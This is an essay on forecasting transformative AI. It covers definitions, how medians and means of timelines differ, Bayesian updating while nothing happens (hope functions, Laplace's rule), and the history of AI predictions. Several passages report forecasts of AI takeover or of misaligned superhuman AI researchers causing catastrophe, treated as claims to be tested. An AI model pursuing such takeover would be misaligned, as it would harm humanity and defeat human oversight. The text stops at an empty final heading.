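# How Long Timelines for Transformative AI Affect Belief, Commitment and Credibility

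## Two kinds of forecast and what would confirm them

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. An AI timeline is a forecast of when it will arrive. In late 2026, some forecasters expect such AI within a year or two and others around the middle of the century, and some of them think it may kill everyone or leave humans permanently without control. Until such AI arrives, or so much time has passed that it plainly will not, all of them hold an unconfirmed belief. How the wait should affect that belief depends first on exactly what they have forecast.

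### Transformative AI and AGI

The term "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) roughly defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Any of three developments would satisfy his more detailed definition. AI systems might become able to do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that drives such a transition. They might become able to do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages. Or a technology centred on AI itself, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, might drive the transition. The rough definition requires the world to have changed, but the conditions on science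 and jobs require only that AI systems be able to do the work, so a forecaster could announce that transformative AI had arrived while the economy still looked much as it had before.

Readers also tend to underrate the size of the change. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser complained that most people took the phrase to mean something like the "fourth industrial revolution" of business conferences. He charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and they changed much more after the industrial revolution than they did because of the Black Death or the two world wars. But *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares four definitions of the term and finds all of them somewhat ambiguous, since people can disagree about what counts as a radical change in welfare, wealth or power.

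Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans across most intellectual work, but forecasters differ widely on how capable it must be. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard and scores AI from 0% to 100% on cognitive tests designed for people. Demis Hassabis, who heads the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, requires the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed training a system on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it derives general relativity, according to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. LEAP, an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, requires AI to outdo professionals in the top tenth across non-physical work, for at most five times what a person costs.

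Forecasts of advanced AI depend largely on the level of capability they require. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, and 22.3% said it already exists, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Some forecasts don't specify a level. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be scored?"), points out that the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. The report scores its predictions from the year before (two right, five partly right, three wrong), but nobody will be able to score this one without first choosing a definition of AGI.

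Either AGI or transformative AI can also arrive without the other. Karnofsky meant "transformative AI" to include systems that greatly speed up science while lacking many human abilities, and a machine could pass an AGI test years before it changed how most people live.

### The most likely year, the median and the mean

A timeline is properly a probability distribution over dates, and no single year sums it up. Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster gives transformative AI the following invented chances, which are concentrated on seven years to keep the arithmetic simple.

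| Year of arrival | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 25% | 35% |
| 2029 | 10% | 45% |
| 2031 | 10% | 55% |
| 2035 | 15% | 70% |
| 2045 | 15% | 85% |
| 2070 | 15% | 100% |

Her mode, the single most likely year, is 2028. Her median, the date by which she gives the event a 50% chance of having happened, falls in 2031. Her mean, the average of the years weighted by their chances, is 2038. The three differ because transformative AI cannot arrive earlier than today but could arrive much later, and the few distant dates raise the mean. If she moved her last 15% from 2070 to 2100, the mean would rise to about 2043 while the mode and median stayed the same. If she thought transformative AI might never arrive, she would have no mean, but she would still have a median as long as she gave "never" less than a 50%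 chance.

Now suppose she writes a story about how transformative AI might arrive and sets it in 2028, which is sensible because no other year is more likely. But she gives a 65% chance that 2028 will end with no transformative AI, so the story is not a forecast that it will arrive that year. The full plot is even less likely. If it has five further events, each with a 70% chance given what came before, the chance that all of it comes true is about 4%.

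*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, shows how easily this goes wrong in public. The project is a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by one of the scenario's writers, disclosed at the time that Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028, that 2027 was still his mode, and that readers might think of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), his co-author Eli Lifland said the scenario involved a trade-off, because vague statements are more likely to be true but a detailed story offers specific hypotheses that people can examine.

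Much of the press missed the distinction. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists newspaper articles that compared the group's old mode with its newer medians, or with the output of a model, and reported the gap as a change of mind. The group had lengthened its timelines by then, but by less than the comparison suggested, and it admits that it had not displayed the old medians prominently. Similarly, a reporter who quoted the forecaster in the table as saying 2028 one month and 2031 the next would report that her forecast had moved back three years when it had not changed.

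### What each forecast claims

A rapid-change forecast is the claim that AI will soon transform the economy, science or daily life. A catastrophe forecast is the claim that AI will cause mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. People often treat them as one because the same writers make both, but different observations would confirm them, at different times.

Evidence of rapid change would appear publicly and gradually. One would expect AI systems to grow more capable, then to speed up research (including research on AI), and then to affect output, wages and the rate of discovery. The evidence as of late 2026 is mostly of the earlier stages. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, summarise a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as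 it used to, and guessed that AI accounts for some 80% of the acceleration. The report led Lifland and colleagues to move their forecasts to much earlier dates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks alone in October, up from 23% in March, and that humans remain central to the work. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and judged that most forecasters had expected too little progress, and that only the heads of AI companies had been a little too optimistic.

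Naam, a sceptic, disputes how fast AI is improving. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a machine can mark. Naam also argues that, inside OpenAI, the length of the real tasks that AI completes with 80% reliability grew far more slowly from June to October than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. This is compatible with OpenAI's own figures, since a success rate can double and still grow more slowly than a very steep curve predicts.

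Each side's evidence has limits that an outsider cannot remove. METR's estimate ranges from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, and thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted some of the findings behind it. OpenAI measured itself. Drawing on METR's own evaluations, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure as they improve. Faster AI research is also not the same as a transformed economy. Within the rapid-change forecast, Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes METR's findings as strong support for shorter timelines but only moderate support for an intelligence explosion, in which AI that has automated AI research keeps accelerating until it far surpasses humans.

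A forecast of rapid change can be proved wrong only if it gives a date and defines the predicted change. "AI will do most paid work by 2030" will be false if AI is not doing most paid work by 1 January 2031, but "AI will soon change everything" is too vague to be refuted. Forecasts can also depend on conditions. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so an industry-wide pause would make their forecast inapplicable without refuting it. Sceptical forecasts need a date and a definition too. "No transformative AI before 2040" gains a little support with each year that passes without such AI, and would be refuted if it arrived in any year before 2040. "AI will hit a wall" cannot be refuted because it gives no date.

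Only the disaster itself would fully confirm a catastrophe forecast, and after an extinction nobody would be left to record the result. Mass death short of extinction would leave witnesses, and a loss of control might too, though they could disagree about whether it had occurred. When Lifland wrote that humanity might no longer be in control of its future within 3 to 12 months, an OpenAI employee objected that some people use such phrases for human extinction and others for a gradual loss of influence. The blogger thezvi reports the exchange in *Quickly, There's No Time* and recommends asking "time until what?" The post distinguishes the dates when AI gains an ability, when it affects the physical world, when human decisions stop mattering, when AI visibly takes over, and when it kills everyone.

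Most catastrophe forecasts are conditional, so they take a long time to refute. Lifland and colleagues hold that AI companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher (make it pursue what its makers intend), and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would be extremely dangerous. To show that they are wrong, someone would have to build such a system and run it safely for some time. Years in which nobody builds one test the predicted date but provide almost no test of the warning about danger, which is why people often object that catastrophe forecasts cannot be tested. Hedging can also make a dated warning hard to refute. In thezvi's summary, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano predicts "potential takeover by AIs within 6-12 months". If no takeover occurs, that does not refute the prediction unless he also states how probable a takeover was.

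A little arithmetic keeps the date and the danger apart. Leaving aside disasters from weaker AI, and assuming that catastrophe would follow arrival quickly:

chance of catastrophe by a date = chance of transformative AI by that date × chance of catastrophe if it comes

Someone who gives transformative AI an 80% chance of arriving by 2036, and a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does, puts the chance of catastrophe by 2036 at 4%. Someone who gives it a 20% chance of arriving by then, but a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does, puts it at 10%. The second person expects AI later but is more worried about the coming decade.

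People hold every combination of these beliefs about speed and danger. Lifland and colleagues expect both speed and grave danger. Hassabis expects AGI soon and talks mainly about physics and curing cancer, although he has also reportedly warned of a serious security incident within about two years. In 2016 Karnofsky thought transformative AI might well be decades away, but he still made its risks a priority. A sceptic may expect neither speed nor disaster. People can also be both hopeful and worried. In the Cybernews survey, 48.5% of researchers expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run and 63.7% found it at least somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, so at least 12% must have given both answers.

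The forecast dates are far apart. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Hassabis's latest estimate for AGI is 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Lee reports a median of 2050 among the LEAP experts, from a survey that closed in May, months before METR's report on Anthropic. The dates range from 2027 to 2050 partly because people disagree about the future and partly because they mean different things by the milestones they predict.

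### Believing, acting and being believed

A quiet period is a stretch of time in which the forecast event has not happened, though AI progress can be very fast during one, as it was in 2026. The length of a quiet period bears on three questions. How much should it lower a person's confidence in the forecast? How does it actually affect the experts and groups who made the forecast, who may abandon it, reinterpret it or hold it more firmly? What does it mean for the careers and money they have staked on it, and for other people's trust in them?

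That last question covers two separate things, both distinct from belief. Commitment is what a person does because of a forecast, and it depends on the stakes as well as the probability. People insure houses that they do not expect to burn. Similarly, Karnofsky claimed only that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, and his organisation made the risks of such AI a major priority on that basis. Someone can also be nearly sure of an event and do nothing because nothing would help.

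A forecaster's credibility depends on what listeners think the forecaster predicted, and a headline may have presented the most likely date as a promise. Speakers also choose their words for effect. Tom's Guide reports that Hassabis has acknowledged using some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. A listener who knows this may discount what he says, whatever he privately believes.

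If 2028 ends without transformative AI, the forecaster in the table has to move some of her probability to later dates. She may still have good reason to stay in the job she took because of the forecast, if the work would be useful were AI to arrive in 2035. A newspaper that printed "2028" beside her name can report that she was wrong.

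## How belief should change while nothing happens

The forecaster in the earlier table gave transformative AI a 35% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. If it hasn't arrived by then, she should strike out the rows for 2027 and 2028 and divide each remaining chance by the remaining 65%. Her 10% for 2029 then becomes about 15%, and her chance of arrival by the end of 2035 falls from 70% to 54%. Her median moves back four years, from 2031 to 2035, after only two years without arrival, even though she has made no mistake.

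How much a quiet period should change a forecaster's belief depends on how she had spread her probability across the years. Someone who expected nothing before 2040 learns very little from a quiet 2028, while someone who was certain of 2027 has to give up the forecast. For everyone in between, Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. The forecaster multiplies the earlier probability of each hypothesis by the chance of the observation if that hypothesis is true, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

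### Looking for a letter in a desk

A search for a lost letter is a simple example of the calculation. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, asked people to imagine an assistant who puts letters in a desk 80% of the time and leaves them elsewhere the other 20%. The desk has eight drawers, and a letter in the desk is equally likely to be in any of them. The searcher opens one drawer after another and finds nothing. Falk and colleagues define two "hope functions". Long-run hope is the chance that the letter is in the desk at all, and short-run hope is the chance that it is in the next drawer.

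Let L0 be the probability, before the search, that the letter is in the desk, n the number of drawers and i the number of drawers that have turned out empty. There are two ways to arrive at i empty drawers. The letter may be in the desk but in one of the n − i unopened drawers, which has a probability of L0 × (n − i)/n. Or it may be elsewhere, which has a probability of 1 − L0 and makes empty drawers certain. By Bayes' rule, long-run hope is the probability that the letter is in an unopened drawer, divided by the sum of both probabilities:

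long-run hope = [L0(n − i)/n] ÷ [L0(n − i)/n + 1 − L0] = L0(n − i) / (n − i·L0)

The unopened drawers are all equally likely, so dividing by their number gives the chance for the next one:

short-run hope = L0 / (n − i·L0)

With an 80% prior and eight drawers, the results are as follows.

| Empty drawers so far | Letter is in the desk | Letter is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
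| 1 | 78% | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

When someone searches a desk drawer by drawer for a letter that an assistant may have left elsewhere, each empty drawer lowers the chance that the letter is in the desk at all (long-run hope). It also raises the chance that the letter is in the next drawer (short-run hope), because if the letter is in the desk, fewer drawers remain where it could be.

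The formula also covers people who start out certain. In "The Six Napoleons", Sherlock Holmes is sure that one of six plaster busts contains a pearl. A thief smashes the first five without finding it, and Holmes finds it in the sixth. His L0 is 100%, so his long-run hope stays at 100% however many busts are empty. If a forecaster is certain that AI will transform the world within some period, waiting cannot change that belief until the period is over. Waiting can never change the belief of a sceptic who gives the event no chance.

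The same reasoning applies to unwelcome events. Falk and colleagues borrow an example from Graham Greene, in which Dr Fischer invites six guests to pull six crackers. Five contain large cheques, and the sixth may contain a bomb. If there is a 50% chance that the bomb is real, the first guest's risk is 1 in 12. If five guests pull safely, the chance that there was ever a bomb falls from 1 in 2 to 1 in 7, but the last guest's risk is also 1 in 7, which is higher than the first guest's. Someone who fears an AI catastrophe can similarly become less sure that it will ever happen and more worried about the coming year, without contradicting herself.

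### The same calculation for a timeline

The formula applies to AI with years in place of drawers. Suppose someone gives transformative AI an 80% chance of arriving in the next 40 years, spread evenly at 2% a year, and a 20% chance of never arriving. If it hasn't arrived after ten years, her long-run hope is 0.8 × 30 / (40 − 8), or 75%. The chance of arrival in the next year is 0.8 / (40 − 8), or 2.5%.

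Her median was 25 years away at the start, because 25 years at 2% add up to 50%. After the quiet decade it is 20 years away, because 20 years at 2.5% add up to 50%. The median date has moved from year 25 to year 30, even though the remaining wait is five years shorter.

| Quiet years so far | Arrives within the 40 years | Arrives in the next year | Arrives in the next ten years | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
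| 0 | 80% | 2% | 20% | year 25 |
| 10 | 75% | 2.5% | 25% | year 30 |
| 20 | 67% | 3.3% | 33% | year 35 |
| 30 | 50% | 5% | 50% | year 40 |
| 35 | 33% | 6.7% | 33% | none |

The post *An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?* asked when the chance of AI in the next ten years should stop rising with each uneventful year and start to fall. With this timeline, that chance rises until year 30 and then falls, because fewer than ten of the 40 years remain. After year 30, it is also more likely than not that AI never arrives, so the forecaster no longer has a median arrival date.

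After ten years, a quarter of the period has passed, but her confidence has dropped by only five points. The drop is small because she gave that decade a 20% chance of containing the event, so a quiet decade was the likely outcome.

### Constant and unknown rates

Searching a desk leaves fewer drawers to check, but waiting for an event doesn't always bring it closer. The hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in the next unit of time, given that it has not happened yet. In the 40-year timeline, this rate rises every year. If someone instead knows that the rate is constant, a year without the event doesn't change how much longer she should expect to wait. At a constant 2.7% a year, the median is 25 years away today and will still be 25 years away after ten years without the event, so the median date moves back by one year for each year that passes.

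Falk and colleagues describe a professor searching for a letter in a desk with eight drawers, who is so absent-minded that she forgets which ones she has already opened. If she is certain that the letter is in the desk, every attempt has the same 1 in 8 chance. If she is only 80% sure, each failure lowers both her hope that the letter is in the desk and her hope that the next attempt will find it. After seven failures, she should give the desk a 61% chance and her next attempt under 8%, whereas a methodical searcher would give both 33%. Short-run hope therefore rises with waiting only if the wait uses up the places or years in which success could come.

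Nobody knows the hazard rate for transformative AI, so each year without it is evidence that the rate is low. Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, in *Intelligence Explosion* (2012), imagined tossing a coin every year since 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. The coin has a fixed but unknown probability of coming up "AI", and they asked how likely 56 years without AI would be at different probabilities. At 90%, the chance is 1 in 10^56. At 10% it is about 0.3%, at 1% about 57%, and at one in a million nearly 100%. The 56 years are strong evidence against any probability that would have made AI likely within a few years, but they do little to distinguish a typical wait of 200 years from one of 2 million.

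By 2026 the number of tosses had risen to 70, which lowers the chance of no success to 0.06% for the 10% coin, but only to 49% for the 1% coin. The choice of starting date matters more. Muehlhauser and Salamon suggest 2008, the year of the first conference on artificial general intelligence, as one alternative. Counting from then gives only 18 tosses by 2026, and a 10% coin has a 15% chance of no success in that many tosses.

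The same comparison works for people. Suppose an optimist gives transformative AI a 60% chance of arriving within five years, a sceptic gives it 10%, and a listener trusts them equally. The optimist therefore gives a 40% chance to five years without it, and the sceptic gives 90%. If those years pass without it, the listener should trust the sceptic a little more than twice as much as the optimist. If it arrives, she should trust the optimist six times as much as the sceptic. A sceptic therefore gains a moderate amount of credibility from each period without transformative AI, but would lose much more if it arrived.

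Laplace's rule of succession extends the coin model to every possible coin at once. Laplace assumed that, before the first toss, the unknown probability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0% and 100%. After n failures and no success, the chance of success on the next attempt is then 1/(n + 2). The chance of k further failures comes from multiplying the chances of failure at each step:

(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + k)/(n + k + 1) = (n + 1)/(n + k + 1)

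This equals one half when k is n + 1, so after n quiet years the median wait is another n + 1 years. Each quiet year therefore moves the median date two years later, one because a year has passed and one because the rate now looks lower.

The three beliefs below all start with a median 25 years away, and then ten quiet years pass. (Under Laplace's rule, 24 quiet years must already have gone by to give that starting point.)

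| Belief | Chance of arrival in the next year | Median wait | Median date moves later by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% spread evenly over 40 years | rises from 2% to 2.5% | falls from 25 to 20 years | 5 years |
| Known constant rate | stays at 2.7% | stays at 25 years | 10 years |
| Unknown constant rate (Laplace) | falls from 3.8% to 2.8% | rises from 25 to 35 years | 20 years |

An outsider who knows only that a forecaster's median date has moved ten years later over the past ten years can't tell whether she has updated properly. The outsider would need to see her whole distribution, or at least her reasons for it.

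### Two problems with Laplace's rule

The answer from Laplace's rule depends on the unit of time. Sevilla and Erdil (2022) illustrate this in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* with two seismologists in a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. Ada treats the decade as one trial and calculates a 2 in 3 chance that the next decade will be quiet too. Byron treats each year as a trial and gets 11/21, or about 52%. They disagree because, before looking at any data, Ada gave a quiet decade a 50% chance and Byron gave it a 1 in 11 chance.

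Sevilla and Erdil remove the problem by making the time slices infinitely thin. After T quiet years, the chance that the next t years will also be quiet is 1/(1 + t/T), whatever unit of time is used, so the median remaining wait equals the wait so far. They warn that the rule does badly when the observation period has been short and there is prior reason to expect a long wait.

AI research may have been such a case, at least in its early years. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson applied Laplace's rule to AGI, meaning software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. After 64 years without AGI, counted from 1956, the rule gives a 1 in 66 chance that it arrives in the next year and a 20% chance that it arrives by 2036. But anyone who had used the rule in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research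 and a 91% chance within ten. Those estimates were too optimistic, since ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, and Davidson argues that this initial over-optimism also inflates the estimate for 2036.

Davidson's remedy is to start with a much lower chance for the first year, based on how often comparable technological projects have succeeded. Davidson prefers a range of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Starting from 1 in 300 gives about a 4% chance of AGI by 2036.

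In this version, 64 years without AGI lower the yearly chance of getting it only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. People who thought from the start that AGI would be hard have little reason to be discouraged that it hasn't arrived. Davidson concludes that the failure so far is not strong evidence against AGI by 2036. Within this framework, anyone who puts the chance of AGI by then below about 5% must be relying mostly on a belief that it was always likely to take centuries or longer.

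### "Always twenty years away"

Open Philanthropy discusses the common complaint that people who forecast AI are biased towards dates twenty years away. If forecasters have said "twenty years" for decades, it can seem that they were never really forecasting.

To be consistent, someone who thinks the yearly chance of transformative AI is constant at 3.4% should give a median estimate of twenty years every time anyone asks, just as a person waiting for a radioactive atom to decay should always quote the same half-life. On that view, any twenty-year period has a 50% chance of passing without transformative AI, so three in a row have a 1 in 8 chance, which is unlucky but hardly enough to refute it.

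Consistency is harder to maintain for a forecaster who was unsure of the rate, as every forecaster of AI should be. Years without transformative AI should have made lower rates look more probable and lengthened her estimate. If her estimate is still twenty years, something must have offset the wait, and she should be able to say what it was. Rapid progress would be a good answer, since better systems may have shortened the estimate by as much as the wait lengthened it.

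Continuing to say that AI is twenty years away is a sign of error when the original reasons implied that the wait would get shorter. Suppose someone said in 2006 that AI needed twenty years of growth in computing power, the growth took place as predicted, and in 2026 she says AI needs another twenty years. Computing power was evidently not the only thing missing, so she needs a new argument as well as a new date. The twenty-year figure may also never have been based on an argument. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, found that dates 15 to 25 years ahead were the most common in a database of 95 predictions, among experts and non-experts alike. Open Philanthropy suggests that people with no idea of the date may choose one 10 to 50 years away, partly because ten years feels like the earliest reasonable answer when there is no clear path to the technology.

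Years without AGI count much more heavily against forecasts with shorter timelines. If the median forecast is always one year away, the chance of AGI arriving is 50% every year, and the chance of ten years passing without it is about 1 in 1,000. If the median is always twenty years away, the chance of ten years passing without it is 71%. A decade without AGI therefore means that a forecaster who kept announcing it for "next year" is almost certainly wrong about the rate, but it barely contradicts one who kept saying "in twenty years".

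The test applies to sceptics as well. A sceptic can repeat "at least thirty years away" every year, and uneventful years alone will never prove her wrong. But if she expected a long wait because AI systems couldn't do certain things, and they have since learnt to do them, she too needs a new argument.

### Why a median date can drift

A natural objection is that a rational person should not be able to predict her own changes of mind, because if she knows her timeline will be longer next year, she should lengthen it now.

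The objection appeals to a real theorem. A person's present probability for an event must equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. *Conservation of Expected Evidence* illustrates the rule with the German witch trials. If an accused woman fled, that counted as proof of guilt, and if she stayed, that counted too, because the devil had supposedly detained her. But fleeing can't be evidence of guilt if staying would be as well. By the same rule, a forecaster who would become more confident after a run of impressive new models must become less confident after a run of disappointing ones, and a sceptic who would be encouraged by disappointing models must let impressive ones count against her view.

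The rule requires the expected change in belief to average zero, but a change in one direction can still be more likely than a change in the other. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues, 2025) proves the rule from the laws of probability and works through an example. An analyst thinks a process is equally likely to succeed exactly half the time or at some other, unknown rate. After five successes in a row, she gives the unknown rate an 84% chance. She now has an 80% chance of seeing another success, which would raise her figure to 90%, and a 20% chance of seeing a failure, which would lower it to 60%. Her confidence in the unknown rate will probably rise, but the possible fall is about four times as large as the possible rise and a quarter as likely, so the average is still 84%.

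A quiet year works the same way, but it slightly lowers the forecaster's long-run hope. At the start of the 40-year timeline, she has a 98% chance of ending the year with no AI and a long-run hope of 79.6%, and a 2% chance of ending it with AI and a long-run hope of 100%. The weighted average is 80%, which is where she began. She should expect her long-run hope to fall in most years, but she would be wrong to lower it in advance.

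A forecaster's median date may drift even on average, because a median is a point on a distribution and not the probability of an event. Suppose an event that has not yet happened has a constant 10% chance of happening each year. The chance that it has happened first passes 50% in year 7, so year 7 is the median. After one year, there is a 10% chance that the event has happened in year 1, and a 90% chance that it has not and the median has moved to year 8. The weighted average of those two dates is 7.3, later than the original 7. The theorem does hold for her probability that the event happens by the end of year 7. That probability starts at 52% and moves to 100% if the event happens in year 1 or to 47% if it does not, and the weighted average is 52%. The theorem also holds for her mean date, which starts at year 10 and moves to year 1 or year 11, with a weighted average of 10.

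The drift looks worse in public than it is. Until the event happens, observers see forecasters' many small disappointments but not the rare, large vindication that would balance them. A series of revisions in one direction therefore doesn't prove bias. Forecasts of many unrelated events would be better evidence. If forecasters gave fifty such events a 2% chance each of happening this year, about one should happen. If none happen year after year, the forecasters' probabilities are too high, even if each small revision looked reasonable.

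The theorem does rule out some predictable changes in belief. If a forecaster expects that, averaged over all the possible results, next year's AI models will make her less confident that AGI will arrive by 2030, she should be less confident today.

### What the waiting models leave out

All these models use only one piece of evidence, that the event has not happened yet. They omit evidence about how close it is, which can easily outweigh a long wait. In the 40-year timeline, the quiet decade lowered the odds of arrival within the period from 4:1 to 3:1. Suppose AI systems do something during that decade that is twice as likely if transformative AI will arrive within the period as if it never will. The odds double to 6:1, and the forecaster's confidence rises to 86%, higher than before the decade began. An observation half as likely in the first case as in the second would have lowered confidence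 from 75% to 60%. Most of the dispute in 2026 is about observations of this kind. Such evidence is how Lifland and colleagues could move their forecasts to earlier dates after METR's report, even though nothing transformative had yet arrived.

Davidson deliberately left such evidence out to find out what one should believe before considering it, and acknowledges that for some people it is the most important evidence. When Davidson wrote, the best AI systems were nowhere near AGI, so the omission made the estimates for the next few years too high. For anyone persuaded by the signs of rapid progress in 2026, the omission now makes those estimates too low.

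Models with a fixed rate also treat all years as roughly alike. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* includes the objection that improving technology should make AGI more likely over time. Davidson partly addresses this by counting trials in units other than calendar years. Under central assumptions, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4% if each year counts as a trial, 8% if the trials are increases in the total amount of research done, and 15% if they are increases in the computing power used for the largest systems. The last two estimates are higher because Davidson expected research and computing to grow quickly, so many trials would occur before 2036. If those trials fail, the same method makes the years after 2020 stronger evidence against AGI than an equal number of years without AGI in the 1970s. Davidson combined several versions to reach an estimate of about 8%, with plausible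 inputs giving a range of 1% to 18%.

Some years also pass without AGI for reasons that have little to do with how hard it is to build. If governments or companies stopped development for three years, the pause would delay the forecast date but provide little evidence about whether AGI was feasible. None of these calculations estimates how dangerous AI would be once it arrived.

The waiting models are most useful when people have nothing better to go on. MIRI's *New Paper*, an announcement from the AI research institute, reports that Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen tried to forecast when people will have a clear idea of how much more progress AGI requires, rather than when AGI will arrive. They compare this to predicting when a plane will start taxiing to the runway, and they propose a Pareto distribution for the wait. Sevilla and Erdil's formula also describes this kind of long-tailed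 distribution. Once the plane is taxiing, its position matters more than how long it stood at the gate. Forecasters who expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 believe, in effect, that this stage has already begun. Sceptics such as Naam think that observers have misjudged the speed of progress.

### What people make of the problem

People find even the desk problem difficult. Falk and colleagues gave it to 61 students (36 psychology undergraduates and 25 high school seniors), along with a matching problem about waiting for a bus. In the bus problem, a tourist arrives at a stop at 11:30 at night. There is a 60% chance that the route is still running, and if it is, the bus is equally likely to come in any of the six five-minute intervals before midnight. Each student answered one problem about long-run hope and one about short-run hope, giving numbers for one and only the direction of change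 for the other.

Thirty-five of the 61 answered that long-run hope falls, and 27 answered that short-run hope rises. Only 12 got both directions right, and none gave a correct set of numbers for either problem. In a pilot study with 42 law students in Jerusalem, 8 got both directions right.

About two thirds of the answers held constant a quantity that should have changed. Some students kept long-run hope fixed. "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!" wrote one. Others kept the chance per drawer at 10% and subtracted ten points for every empty drawer, which gives 70% after one, 40% after four and 10% after seven. The correct answers are 78%, 67% and 33%. Falk and colleagues think that many students saw the probability as a property of the desk, when it should have described what the searcher knows. All the students had taken some statistics, and several seem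 to have overapplied the lesson that past coin flips don't affect the next one.

Both mistakes have counterparts in arguments about AI. A believer who still says 80% after every quiet year has kept long-run hope fixed. A critic who subtracts two percentage points for every quiet year of the 40-year timeline would put the chance at 60% after a decade, when it should be 75%. The experiment gives good reason not to trust an intuitive sense of how much a wait should count, though it doesn't show that professional forecasters make these mistakes, since none took part.

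Rewording the problem helped considerably. In the new version, the desk had ten drawers, two of them locked, and the letter was certain to be in one of the ten. The probabilities are the same as before, but the two locked drawers now represent the 20% chance that the letter is elsewhere. After four empty drawers, six remain, four of them unlocked, so the chance that the letter is in an unlocked drawer is 4 in 6. In one survey, 18 of 54 students answered this version correctly. In another, of 109 students in Jerusalem, 44% were right about long-run hope and 67% about short-run hope.

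All 163 students got the numbers wrong in the bus problem, including 68 in the Jerusalem survey who had solved the corresponding desk problem immediately before. Falk and colleagues suggest that nothing in the bus story naturally corresponds to the locked drawers. To make the two match, one would have to imagine a bus certain to come by 12:20 and a tourist who gives up at midnight.

A timeline can also include the possibility that transformative AI never arrives. Suppose the 40-year forecast has 50 equally likely slots, one for each year and ten labelled "never". The chance of arrival then starts at 80%. Ten years without transformative AI eliminate ten slots. Of the 40 that remain, 30 are years, so the chance falls to 75%.

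## How published AI forecasts have moved

The calculations in the last section describe how a median date should move when time passes and nothing else happens. Researchers have published dates for AI since the 1960s, so one can compare those calculations with how real forecasts have moved.

### Early predictions

In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Two years later Marvin Minsky of MIT expected researchers to largely solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. Neither forecast came true. Funding collapsed in the mid-1970s, when the British and American governments lost patience with slow results, and again in the late 1980s, when companies stopped buying expert systems (programs that applied rules collected from human specialists).

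In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) examined five well-known cases, including those of the philosopher and AI critic Hubert Dreyfus and of enthusiasts such as Ray Kurzweil. They judged experts to be generally overconfident.

Armstrong and Sotala used a database in which forecasts cluster 15 to 25 years ahead and experts contradict one another. They also reported that they could not tell experts' predictions from other people's, which might mean that AI researchers have no special knowledge of the date. But Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this finding to a mistake in how they had built and read a spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

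Public predictions are also a skewed sample of what researchers believed. In the early 1970s Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, surveyed about ten times as many people as are known to have made public predictions before 1980. Most respondents apparently did not expect human-level AI by 2014. The database seems to count the whole survey as one prediction. Because Simon and Minsky were bold and wrong, people still quote them far more often than colleagues who expected human-level AI to take fifty years.

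### The dates behind *AI 2027*

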